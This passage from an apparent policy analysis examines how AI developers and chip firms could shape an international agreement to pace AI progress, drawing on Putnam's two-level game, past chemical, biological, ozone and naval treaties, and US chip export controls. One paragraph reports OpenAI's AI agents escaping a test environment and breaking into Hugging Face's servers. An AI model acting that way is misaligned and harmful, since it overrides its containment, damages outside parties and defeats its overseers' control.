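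The share-offering documents suggest the same thing. As Mowshowitz reads them, Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. Rijo reported that on 2 November the company warned investors it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In a further amendment eight days later, it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

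The clearest evidence of what staff at AI developers think is *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement published on 28 July 2026. The signers wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may need to buy time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers asked for preparations for a slowdown, not for an immediate one.

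On the first day the statement had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

The number is less impressive as a share of the workforce. Mowshowitz cites a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. Some of the others may not have seen the statement, or may have disagreed with it. He notes that senior employees were much more likely to sign.

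OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This makes the statement better evidence about the companies than a staff protest would have been, because managers publicly supported the request. It also means the companies helped decide what their employees asked for.

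The wording was vague enough for people with very different views to sign. Nate Soares of MIRI, the nonprofit behind the draft treaty that would halt large training runs, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise. It is therefore unclear how many signers would support the specific numerical limit that an agreement would need, and some would probably object to it.

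By early October OpenAI was in open conflict with some of its safety staff. It had dismissed the researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

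The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

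OpenAI has not explained publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The dispute matters for verification either way, because outside inspectors depend on employees who are willing to answer questions, and the three researchers feared that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals had discouraged people from speaking freely. Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting their secrets, so an agreement would need to spell out what staff may tell inspectors and protect those who follow the rules.

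In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, put outside pressure on Anthropic by organising a statement that called it "not a safe AI company" (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, November 2026). The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped pause commitments. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

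The statement appeared on 18 November, in the same week as Anthropic's share offering. On 17 November, Anthropic had estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. Zinner reported that the final price was $83 and that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Investors evidently bought despite critics' accusations, though nobody can know what the price would have been without them.

### Putnam's two-level game

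Diplomats have long faced a similar problem. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. At the first level, negotiators from different countries try to reach a tentative deal. At the second, each negotiator needs consent at home. This consent may be a formal vote in a legislature, or the support of ministries, unions or industries that could later wreck the deal.

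Putnam used the term "win-set", here called the acceptable range, for all the deals that would win the necessary consent in a country. Two countries can agree only if their ranges overlap, which is more likely when the ranges are wider. Putnam listed three things that affect their width: the interests and power of domestic groups, the rules for ratification, and what the negotiators do to win support. Requiring approval from two-thirds of a legislature, for example, gives a narrower range than requiring a simple majority.

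Putnam distinguished between breaking a deal on purpose and failing to deliver because a party cannot win consent at home. He called the latter "involuntary defection". A company would defect involuntarily if its chief executive signed a promise in good faith and the board then overruled it.

His main example was the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, a faction already wanted what the other country was asking for, and the deal helped that faction win at home. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* might play a similar role inside AI developers. They have said that their companies cannot slow down alone, so a rival state's offer to slow down too would strengthen their case.

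### A third level inside the firm

Adding a third level, bargaining inside the company, helps in analyzing an agreement on AI. A government may need the cooperation of a developer or chip firm, whose chief executive may in turn need the consent of the board, the controlling shareholders, key staff and large suppliers. The company can agree only to deals that everyone able to block its decisions would accept.

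Suppose that each party *i* accepts any limit between a minimum *aᵢ* and a maximum *bᵢ*. A deal is possible only if

the highest *aᵢ* ≤ the lowest *bᵢ*

The possible deals lie between those two numbers. The most demanding party at each end sets the limit, so a concession by anyone else doesn't change the range.

In an invented example, two states are negotiating a cap on the growth of compute. The cap is set on a scale from 0, which allows no growth, to 100, which allows compute to grow as fast as companies had planned. State A would accept a cap from 40 to 80, and state B one from 30 to 70. State A is home to an AI developer that needs a cap of at least 60 and a chip firm that needs at least 75. The chip firm needs a higher cap because it earns its money by selling more chips every year, while the developer can still earn money from its existing models.

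| Situation | Highest minimum | Lowest maximum | Possible caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two states alone | 40 (state A) | 70 (state B) | 40 to 70 |
| With the developer | 60 (developer) | 70 (state B) | 60 to 70 |
| With the chip firm too | 75 (chip firm) | 70 (state B) | None |
| State A compensates the chip firm | 65 (chip firm) | 70 (state B) | 65 to 70 |

The two governments could easily agree on a cap on their own. If they also need the chip firm's consent, no deal is possible, because the firm's minimum of 75 is above state B's maximum of 70. If state A offers compensation, such as a promise to buy unsold chips, and the firm lowers its minimum to 65, any cap from 65 to 70 would work.

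The amount of that compensation depends on the cap. Suppose the chip firm loses $2 billion in profit for every point the cap is set below 75. A cap of 70 would require $10 billion in compensation, and a cap of 65 would require $20 billion. The firm has an incentive to exaggerate its losses. To check them, State A would need to see the firm's order book and costs, which the firm knows much better than any official does.

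Changes inside a company can move these numbers in either direction. If the chip firm has accepted compensation but the developer's board then appoints a more ambitious chief executive who will accept nothing below 72, no deal is possible, because state B will not go above 70. A more cautious chief executive who would accept 50 makes no difference, because the chip firm still needs 65. Diplomats could therefore spend months persuading a developer to accept a lower number and be no closer to an agreement.

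A staff revolt can also push the cap down or up. If the developer's engineers threaten to leave unless the cap is 67 or lower, and the company cannot replace them, the range of possible caps narrows to between 65 and 67. If the engineers instead fear for the value of their shares and demand a cap of at least 68, the range becomes 68 to 70. If the company had to satisfy both groups, no deal would be possible.

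The third level also shows where to look for concessions. A single group may set the developer's minimum of 60. Perhaps its chief executive would accept 45, its board 50 and its staff 40, but the company could not pay for the compute it has already ordered under any cap below 60. Persuading the chief executive would then not lower the minimum, but getting suppliers to spread their contracts over a longer period might lower it to 50. Commitments as large as Anthropic's could be a real problem for a government that wanted a strict limit on total compute.

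A company's minimum may also depend on who else has agreed. The developer might accept a cap of 60 if its rivals have to follow it, but demand 90 if they do not. Anthropic took roughly this position when it dropped its pause commitments. Negotiators who ask each company separately what it would accept could easily conclude that no deal is possible.

The model makes companies look more powerful than they are. They have no formal veto, and a government may be able to impose a cap they dislike. In that case, their minimum is better understood as the point at which the government starts to face lawsuits, lobbying, lost expertise and perhaps companies moving abroad. State A might decide that a cap of 70 is worth a dispute with the chip firm. Real agreements also cover several issues at once, which gives negotiators more room to bargain. A chip firm might accept slower growth in exchange for access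 to a foreign market.

### When a narrow range helps a negotiator

A company that is hard to satisfy can help its government get a better deal. Suppose that state A wants a high cap and state B wants a low one. If only the two governments have to agree, they can choose any cap from 40 to 70, and splitting the difference gives 55. If state A also needs its developer's consent, it cannot accept a cap below 60. Splitting the difference between 60 and 70 then gives 65, which is ten points better for state A.

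The economist Thomas Schelling had argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who is constrained at home can refuse a concession without seeming unreasonable, and Putnam built on this argument. The risk is that the range of acceptable deals becomes too narrow for any agreement, as happens to state A when the uncompensated chip firm is at the table.

The tactic also depends on whether the other side believes it. Putnam observed that an entrenched dictatorship's negotiators find it harder than a democracy's to claim that domestic pressure prevents them from making concessions. Chinese negotiators would probably struggle to convince anyone that a Chinese AI company was blocking a deal. The American government now has a similar difficulty, because its June directive led Anthropic to disable its newest models within hours. China could reasonably reply that Washington can order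 its developers to comply.

Some corporate constraints are easier to check. Anthropic has published its compute commitments, so a foreign government can see that a strict cap would be expensive. It can also read the companies' share structures. An American negotiator who claimed that public shareholders would never allow Anthropic or Google to slow down would have a weak case, because the founders can outvote those shareholders at both companies. The same claim about Nvidia would be more plausible, because its investors could replace the board.

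## How industry shaped earlier treaties on chemicals, germs, ozone and warships

Companies have both helped and hindered past negotiations to limit technologies they made. Chemical companies helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the makers of ozone-destroying gases eventually supported the Montreal Protocol. Drug companies resisted inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, and American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist who tried to wreck a naval conference in 1927. The chemical weapons and ozone negotiations produced working treaties, while the talks on biological inspections and warships collapsed, though industry was probably not the main cause of either collapse.

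### Chemical weapons

American chemical companies had once opposed this kind of treaty. Some had made poison gas in the First World War, and they later successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 protocol on gas warfare, which the United States did not ratify until 1975. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, traces the industry's change of mind to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could seriously damage their image.

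In 1978, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical capacity, began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made such weapons, so they would lose no sales. They also wanted to help shape a treaty rather than be handed one they disliked, and they knew how bad it would look to oppose a ban on poison gas.

The association formed a working group of senior executives from ten large companies, who met American officials regularly. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, diplomats met representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. An international industry forum then held regular meetings in Geneva, where governments were negotiating the treaty. Its experts helped design procedures for inspecting commercial plants and won several provisions that protect trade secrets.

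In June 1991 the chemical industry asked for more inspections than governments had planned. The draft Chemical Weapons Convention covered plants that handled chemicals with known weapons uses, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would have made it harder to hide production in an ordinary factory, and would have spread the burden of inspection to competitors elsewhere. Negotiators accepted part of the proposal. The US government first favoured it, then helped to narrow it to keep routine inspectors out of some sensitive military sites. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that military secrets had caused much more trouble in the negotiations than trade secrets had.

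The CMA also tested the rules on its own members by holding seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House fact sheet from the 1997 ratification debate archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Opponents drew a different lesson from government-sponsored trials. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned that companies could lose confidential information and that as many as 8,000 might face new reporting duties. The White House expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 companies. It thought that over 90% of these would do little more than fill in a two-page form each year, and that about 140 would face routine inspections.

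American firms also had a reason to want the United States to join the treaty. Members may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, and three years after the treaty took effect this ban extended to a second group with some commercial uses. The CMA estimated that $500 million to $600 million a year in trade would be at risk if the United States stayed out. That was about 1% of the industry's total exports, which CMA president Fred Webber put at $60 billion in a letter reproduced in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*. The penalty was modest, but it did not need to be large because the treaty cost most firms very little.

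The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Nobody knows how many votes the chemical industry changed, but its support made it hard for opponents to argue that they were protecting American business.

### Managed access in practice

A chemical plant's most valuable secrets may be a catalyst, a reaction temperature or a customer list. Inspectors need to know only whether the plant is making chemicals for weapons or diverting them to that use. Managed access is a set of rules that lets inspectors check a fact like this while the site's operator protects all other information.

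The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. It also covers ordinary plants that make other organic chemicals in large amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

| Type of plant | Notice before inspection | Length of inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
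| Schedule 1: weapons agents, almost no commercial use | 24 hours | Agreed for each site | 11 |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with some commercial use | 48 hours | Up to 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals industry uses in bulk | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours | 10 |
| Other chemical production plants | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours | 130 |

Sources: Office of Technology Assessment for the rules, OPCW for the 2025 figures.

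Before an inspection, the company declares to its own government what it makes and roughly how much, and the government passes this to the OPCW. After the OPCW announces a visit, the company has time to put away documents and cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. The inspectors then tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and sometimes take samples. Their instruments can run in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample only with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty, so the inspectors learn whether any of these chemicals are present but not what else is in the sample.

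If a company wants to keep inspectors out of an area, its government is expected to offer them another way to answer their question. In the United States, officials can get a warrant if an owner refuses entry altogether. Managed-access rules apply most clearly to the "other" plants, which accounted for 65% of industry inspections in 2025.

The system has operated for almost three decades. By the end of August 2025, inspectors had made 4,891 industry visits in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections in 39 countries during 2025 and warns that rising costs and poor security might prevent the OPCW from completing the 210 it had planned for 2026. Member states approved 241 for 2027, which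 India (2025) described as a return to the pre-pandemic level. The OPCW's whole budget for 2026 is about €83 million, according to its budget decision (OPCW, 2025), and 32 member states were behind on their payments.

These visits are good evidence that foreign inspectors can enter private plants regularly without provoking industry opposition, but weaker evidence that inspections catch cheating. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and the OPCW later verified the destruction of all its declared weapons, but the government had kept part of its programme secret. By March 2026 the OPCW had settled only 7 of 26 open questions about Syria's declarations. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, which only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's council can stop, but no member has ever done so.

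The burden was also less equal in practice than the industry had hoped. The United States submitted its companies' declarations years late, so inspectors could not visit most of its industry. According to the Acronym Institute, European governments complained that their firms were receiving close to 60% of industry inspections. The industry has kept trying to limit what the OPCW does. ICCA, the international association of chemical companies, objects that some of the OPCW's work on chemical safety could imply that the industry is fundamentally unsafe.

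### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. In 1995 member states began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would add declarations of relevant laboratories and factories, routine visits, and investigations of suspected violations.

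PhRMA, the American drug companies' trade association, warned in 1998 that inspections could expose proprietary information, harm companies' reputations and add costs that would raise medicine prices, according to BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*. Some of the industry's wariness came from a 1994 visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The State Department had arranged the visit under a separate agreement on past weapons work and handled it badly.

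PhRMA had not objected to inspections in general. In 1997 the White House listed it among the organisations that supported the chemical treaty. But a drug company may have more to lose from a biological inspection than a chemical company has from a chemical one. If an inspector carries away a few cells of a microbe that a company has spent years improving, a competitor that obtains them can grow as many as it likes.

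In March 2001 the chairman of the negotiations, Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text of the protocol. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, saying it would not help the United States verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks collapsed because they needed consensus among 56 countries.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, draw lessons for AI from this history and attribute the American rejection to concerns about proprietary information. Those concerns contributed, but the rest of the evidence suggests they were not the main reason. According to USINFO (2001), a US government news service, Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. He had an obvious reason to deny it, but the Defense Department and the CIA were also running secret research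 on defences against germ weapons, which inspectors might have exposed. An interagency review found 37 serious problems with the text, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The reviewing officials concluded that the protocol would endanger both biodefence work and trade secrets and still fail to stop a determined violator.

This last objection had some merit. The chemical treaty can use thresholds measured in kilograms or tonnes because a militarily useful stock of nerve agent is large. But operators can grow a vial of bacteria into a large stock within weeks, in the same fermenters that make vaccines, and then sterilise the equipment. Dando and Whitby (2024) quote Mahley's later complaint that the chemical treaty had been an "albatross" for the biological negotiations because many delegates treated it as a model.

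Other governments might have blocked the protocol even if the United States had accepted it. Ward (2004) argued in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have deadlocked anyway, because some participants had wanted to weaken the convention all along. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* describes hard-line members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, as no keener on a protocol than the United States was.

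The drug industry's objections also seem to have been negotiable. PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists wrote a joint paper, republished by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016), supporting visits in which the host country and the inspectors negotiate access. After the talks failed, CSIS (2004), a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections. They were testing a proposal by earlier industry experts, who believed inspectors could monitor drug plants without exposing trade secrets. The chemical industry had run such trials before the chemical weapons treaty came up for ratification.

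Industry probably did most of its damage indirectly, by pressing for tight limits on what inspectors could see and when an investigation could start. Those limits weakened the draft, and American officials then rejected it partly for being weak. But the government chose to give the companies' demands so much weight, and it had its own reasons for wanting to limit inspectors' access.

### The ozone layer

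The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and solvents. It is an environmental treaty, but like any agreement on AI, it required governments to restrict a profitable product that private companies made and sold worldwide.

DuPont, an American company, was the largest producer of CFCs, with about a quarter of the world market. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. For the next decade it argued that the evidence fell short. In 1980 producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight further regulation. Around the same time, DuPont largely stopped its research on substitutes as the threat of regulation receded.

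In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would support international limits on CFCs, and DuPont called for a worldwide limit too. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had made the science more worrying. An environmental group had also sued the US government to force it to regulate, so American producers might face rules that did not apply to their foreign rivals. This had already happened in 1978, when the United States banned most CFC aerosols and most European countries did not. DuPont had also told regulators that substitutes could be ready in about five years if companies had a reason to buy them. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would switch without a rule.

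European officials suspected that DuPont had secretly developed substitutes for CFCs and wanted a treaty in order to sell them. Some later scholars also emphasise profit, since DuPont could expect to do well in a market for more expensive and complicated chemicals that smaller producers would struggle to make. But DuPont had no finished product in 1986, and it did not lead governments towards a ban. The protocol that governments adopted in September 1987 required a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988 DuPont refused a request from three senators to stop producing them. Less than two weeks later a scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. In 1990 governments agreed on a full phase-out.

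The prospect of a treaty limit made research on CFC substitutes worthwhile, and the substitutes then made it easier for industry to support a stricter limit. It must also have helped that CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue.

The Montreal Protocol barred its members from importing CFCs from non-member countries, and later from exporting to them. Producers in those countries would lose most of their foreign customers, so companies could not escape the limits by moving factories there. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it. China and India joined after the fund was created. Every UN member state has since ratified the protocol.

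Industry experts have sat on the protocol's technical panels since 1989. They advise governments on where companies can replace the restricted chemicals and how fast, but they have no vote on the limits. Many came from companies that used CFCs rather than sold them. Electronics manufacturers, for example, had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent. Their engineers found that other cleaning methods, or no cleaning at all, often worked as well, so they had little reason to defend the solvent. The arrangement worked less smoothly for methyl bromide, a pesticide that the protocol also restricts, because growers depended on it and the experts often disagreed about whether alternatives were good enough.

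From 1988, more than a dozen of the producers also shared the cost of testing whether the leading substitutes were toxic.

### Warships

The Geneva Naval Conference of 1927 is the best-known case of arms makers trying to sabotage an arms control negotiation. The 1922 Washington treaty had limited battleships but not the number of cruisers navies could build. President Calvin Coolidge invited the other naval powers to extend the limits, and Britain and Japan took part. The talks opened in June and broke down in early August.

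Bethlehem Shipbuilding, Newport News Shipbuilding and American Brown Boveri, which owned the New York Shipbuilding Corporation, had hired a lobbyist named William Shearer to attend the Geneva naval conference. Orders for merchant ships had been scarce since the First World War, and the three American companies wanted to build cruisers. Shearer had no official position and did not disclose who was paying him. He entertained American journalists and naval officers and supplied them with technical material and anti-British stories.

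The public learned of the arrangement only because Shearer sued the shipbuilders in 1929, saying they had paid him about $51,000 and owed him another $258,000. President Herbert Hoover denounced the arrangement, and the Senate held hearings. The executives testified that they had sent Shearer merely to observe. Shearer boasted that he had helped break up the conference, but he had good reason to exaggerate his success because he was suing for a fee.

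Historians generally give him little credit. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes, of which 15 would be large ships of 10,000 tons and 55 smaller ones of 7,500 tons:

(15 × 10,000) + (55 × 7,500) = 562,500 tons

The United States wanted the same total tonnage as Britain and first proposed a limit of no more than 300,000 tons each. It also wanted to build mostly large cruisers, because it had few overseas bases where smaller ships could refuel. The governments had done little to narrow these differences beforehand, and they gave naval officers a leading part in the talks. The two sides had no terms they could both accept, and journalists' articles had not caused that. At most, Shearer made the atmosphere worse and compromise a little harder to defend at home.

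The London Naval Conference of 1930 supports this view. Britain reduced its requirement to 50 cruisers, and Britain and the United States agreed on 339,000 tons and 323,500 tons respectively. The shipbuilders presumably still wanted orders, but the agreement succeeded because political leaders had negotiated its main terms in advance. The comparison is imperfect because the scandal had discredited Shearer by then and Congress had already authorised 15 new cruisers in 1929.

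### The conditions that recur

Four conditions seem to have affected how firms behaved. The firms had something else to sell, their rivals faced the same limits, countries were worse off outside the agreement, and inspections did not expose valuable secrets.

| Condition | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone | Warships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms could do without the restricted product | Yes, they had stopped making it | Yes | Yes, once substitutes were in sight | No |
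| Rivals faced the same limits | Largely | Doubtful, as American firms led the field | Yes, with extra time for poorer countries | The governments could not agree |
| Outsiders paid a price | Yes, limits on trade | No comparable trade ban | Yes, bans on trade | No |
| Secrets stayed protected | Largely | Drug companies doubted it | Rarely at issue, as there were no plant inspections | Rarely at issue |

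Four cases cannot prove that any of these conditions is necessary. All four are well known and industry's role in them was unusually visible, so the list leaves out treaties that firms ignored or quietly killed early on. The conditions also tend to appear together in the two successes, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Other explanations also fit. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable, and they contrast chemical weapons with nuclear ones. If they are right, the chemical treaty might have succeeded with a less helpful industry, and even a very friendly AI industry might not be enough to secure limits on a technology that governments consider decisive. The conditions are best treated as a checklist for negotiators.

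Whether AI developers would have something else to sell depends on what the agreement limits. A ban on models that help people make biological weapons would resemble the chemical treaty, because no developer relies on that ability for its income. A cap on training would restrict the main thing developers compete on, though they could still sell access to their existing models. If all their rivals were capped too, those models would keep their value for longer.

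A cap on production fails this test for chip firms. CFCs were about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while chips and equipment for data centres account for around 90% of Nvidia's. TSMC is somewhat less exposed because it also makes chips for phones and other products. An agreement that required new chips with built-in monitoring might suit chip designers better than a cap, since customers would have to replace old hardware. Nvidia would then be in something like DuPont's position in 1986, if its rivals had to meet the same rule.

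AI developers such as Anthropic, and many of their employees, already ask for limits that apply equally to their rivals. The chemical industry's 1991 proposal suggests that such firms may even favour broad inspections if their competitors are inspected too. But no arrangement yet covers both American and Chinese developers, so nobody can currently offer them equal limits.

Equal treatment is harder to define for chip firms. Letting every country make the same number of chips would force Nvidia to cut far more than Huawei, while cutting every firm's output by the same percentage would make the American lead permanent, which China would presumably reject. Britain and the United States had a similar dispute over cruisers, in which Britain argued from its needs and the United States from parity, and they didn't settle it until 1930.

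Belfield proposes barring countries outside the agreement from importing advanced chips. This would probably hurt them more than the trade limits in the chemical and ozone treaties hurt non-members. Existing export controls already use part of this leverage, and it will weaken as China builds its own chip supply chain.

The threat would give American companies less reason to want their own government to join. Webber's members feared losing customers in countries that had ratified the chemical treaty. Nvidia's largest customers are American cloud companies, which would keep buying its chips if the United States stayed out. Being outside the agreement would hurt ASML and TSMC more, because they sell most of what they make to foreign customers, and it would hurt any American firm that needed their products even more.

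In their need to protect secrets, AI developers are closer to the drug companies than to the chemical companies. A model's weights resemble a drug company's improved microbe, because a thief who copies them once has the whole product. Inspectors would therefore need to check how a developer uses its computers without getting access to the weights, and researchers are still working on ways to do this.

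Chip factories are more like chemical plants. TSMC's manufacturing process is extremely valuable, but an inspector who only counts finished AI chips doesn't need to see most of it. The factory could cover its equipment and open its shipping records, much as a chemical plant does. TSMC might object to revealing how many chips each customer buys, so the inspectors would also need strict confidentiality rules.

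AI and chip companies could easily copy the chemical industry's trial inspections because these do not require a treaty. A chip firm and an AI developer could each invite a mock inspection team to one site, agree on a single fact for the team to establish, and find out what else the team learned. The drug companies' experts were still planning such trials three years after the biological negotiations collapsed.

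## How chip companies are drawn into export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It depends on Nvidia and other companies to measure their own products, check their customers and keep the records. These controls are not arms control, because China never agreed to them, but an agreement on AI chips would need companies to do much of the same work.

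### From a threshold to a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence. It scores each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives an export-control score of about 15,800. The chip does roughly twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about the same at either precision, and a company can't lower it by quoting the 8-bit figure.

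The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms for selling chips like the H200 to China. It covers chips that score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. BIS considers applications for these chips case by case, and it presumes that it will refuse anything more powerful. A sale works like this:

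1. The company works out its chip's score and finds the matching entry on the control list, normally without asking BIS first.
2. It applies for a licence. It certifies, with data, that the sale will not delay American customers' orders and that it will ship no more than half as many of these chips to China as to users in the United States.
3. It describes how the buyer will screen its own customers, and it lists anyone based in China, Russia or six other places who will use the chips remotely.
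4. Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips.
5. The company keeps its records for five years, and BIS can check what it certified.

BIS puts the time needed for its standard application form at 29.7 minutes, which presumably leaves out most of the work behind those certificates.

A Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by moving its data centre abroad. A firm counts as Chinese wherever it operates if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which restated a requirement from November 2023.

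### What the company decides for itself

A company can design a chip to fall just below a threshold. The 2022 rule covered powerful chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, and Nvidia's A100 exchanged exactly 600. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the same chip with the connection slowed to 400.

A year later BIS changed the test, dropping connection speed and looking instead at a chip's score and its score per square millimetre. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes the aim as closing loopholes. Nvidia responded with the H20.

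| Chip | Limit | The chip's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 600 gigabytes a second between chips (2022) | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | Score of 2,400, for a chip of its density (2023) | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H200 | Score of 21,000 (2026) | About 15,800 |
| AMD MI325X | Score of 21,000 (2026) | About 20,900 |

The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory, which made it poor for training models but good for running them. Selling it was legal, but under an agreement between rival states, similar sales could do more harm because the other side might see them as cheating.

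The 2026 rule makes such designs harder. It applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and applicants must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. The government seems to have set the limit to fit existing products, since AMD's chip falls just inside it.

Companies also choose how closely to check their customers. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later, according to a government statement reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). By then the two companies had done $12 billion in deals, according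 to reports cited in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Because demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can also set its own conditions. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company now requires smaller cloud companies to hand over customer lists before it allocates any chips, and that it can take chips back if a data centre runs late. Nvidia would therefore already have much of the information a government would need for a register of who uses AI chips.

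### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Critics objected that the government was selling exemptions from a national security rule, and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

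The Chinese government then discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips. Regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the chips contained tracking features or a "backdoor", which Nvidia denied. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20. This time the government would take 25%. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China, which let the government collect its share as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This probably also helped with the constitutional objection, because a tariff is a tax on imports.

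The United States cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Together they could have bought about 750,000 chips, which is more computing capacity than Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) gives a higher limit of 100,000 chips per company.

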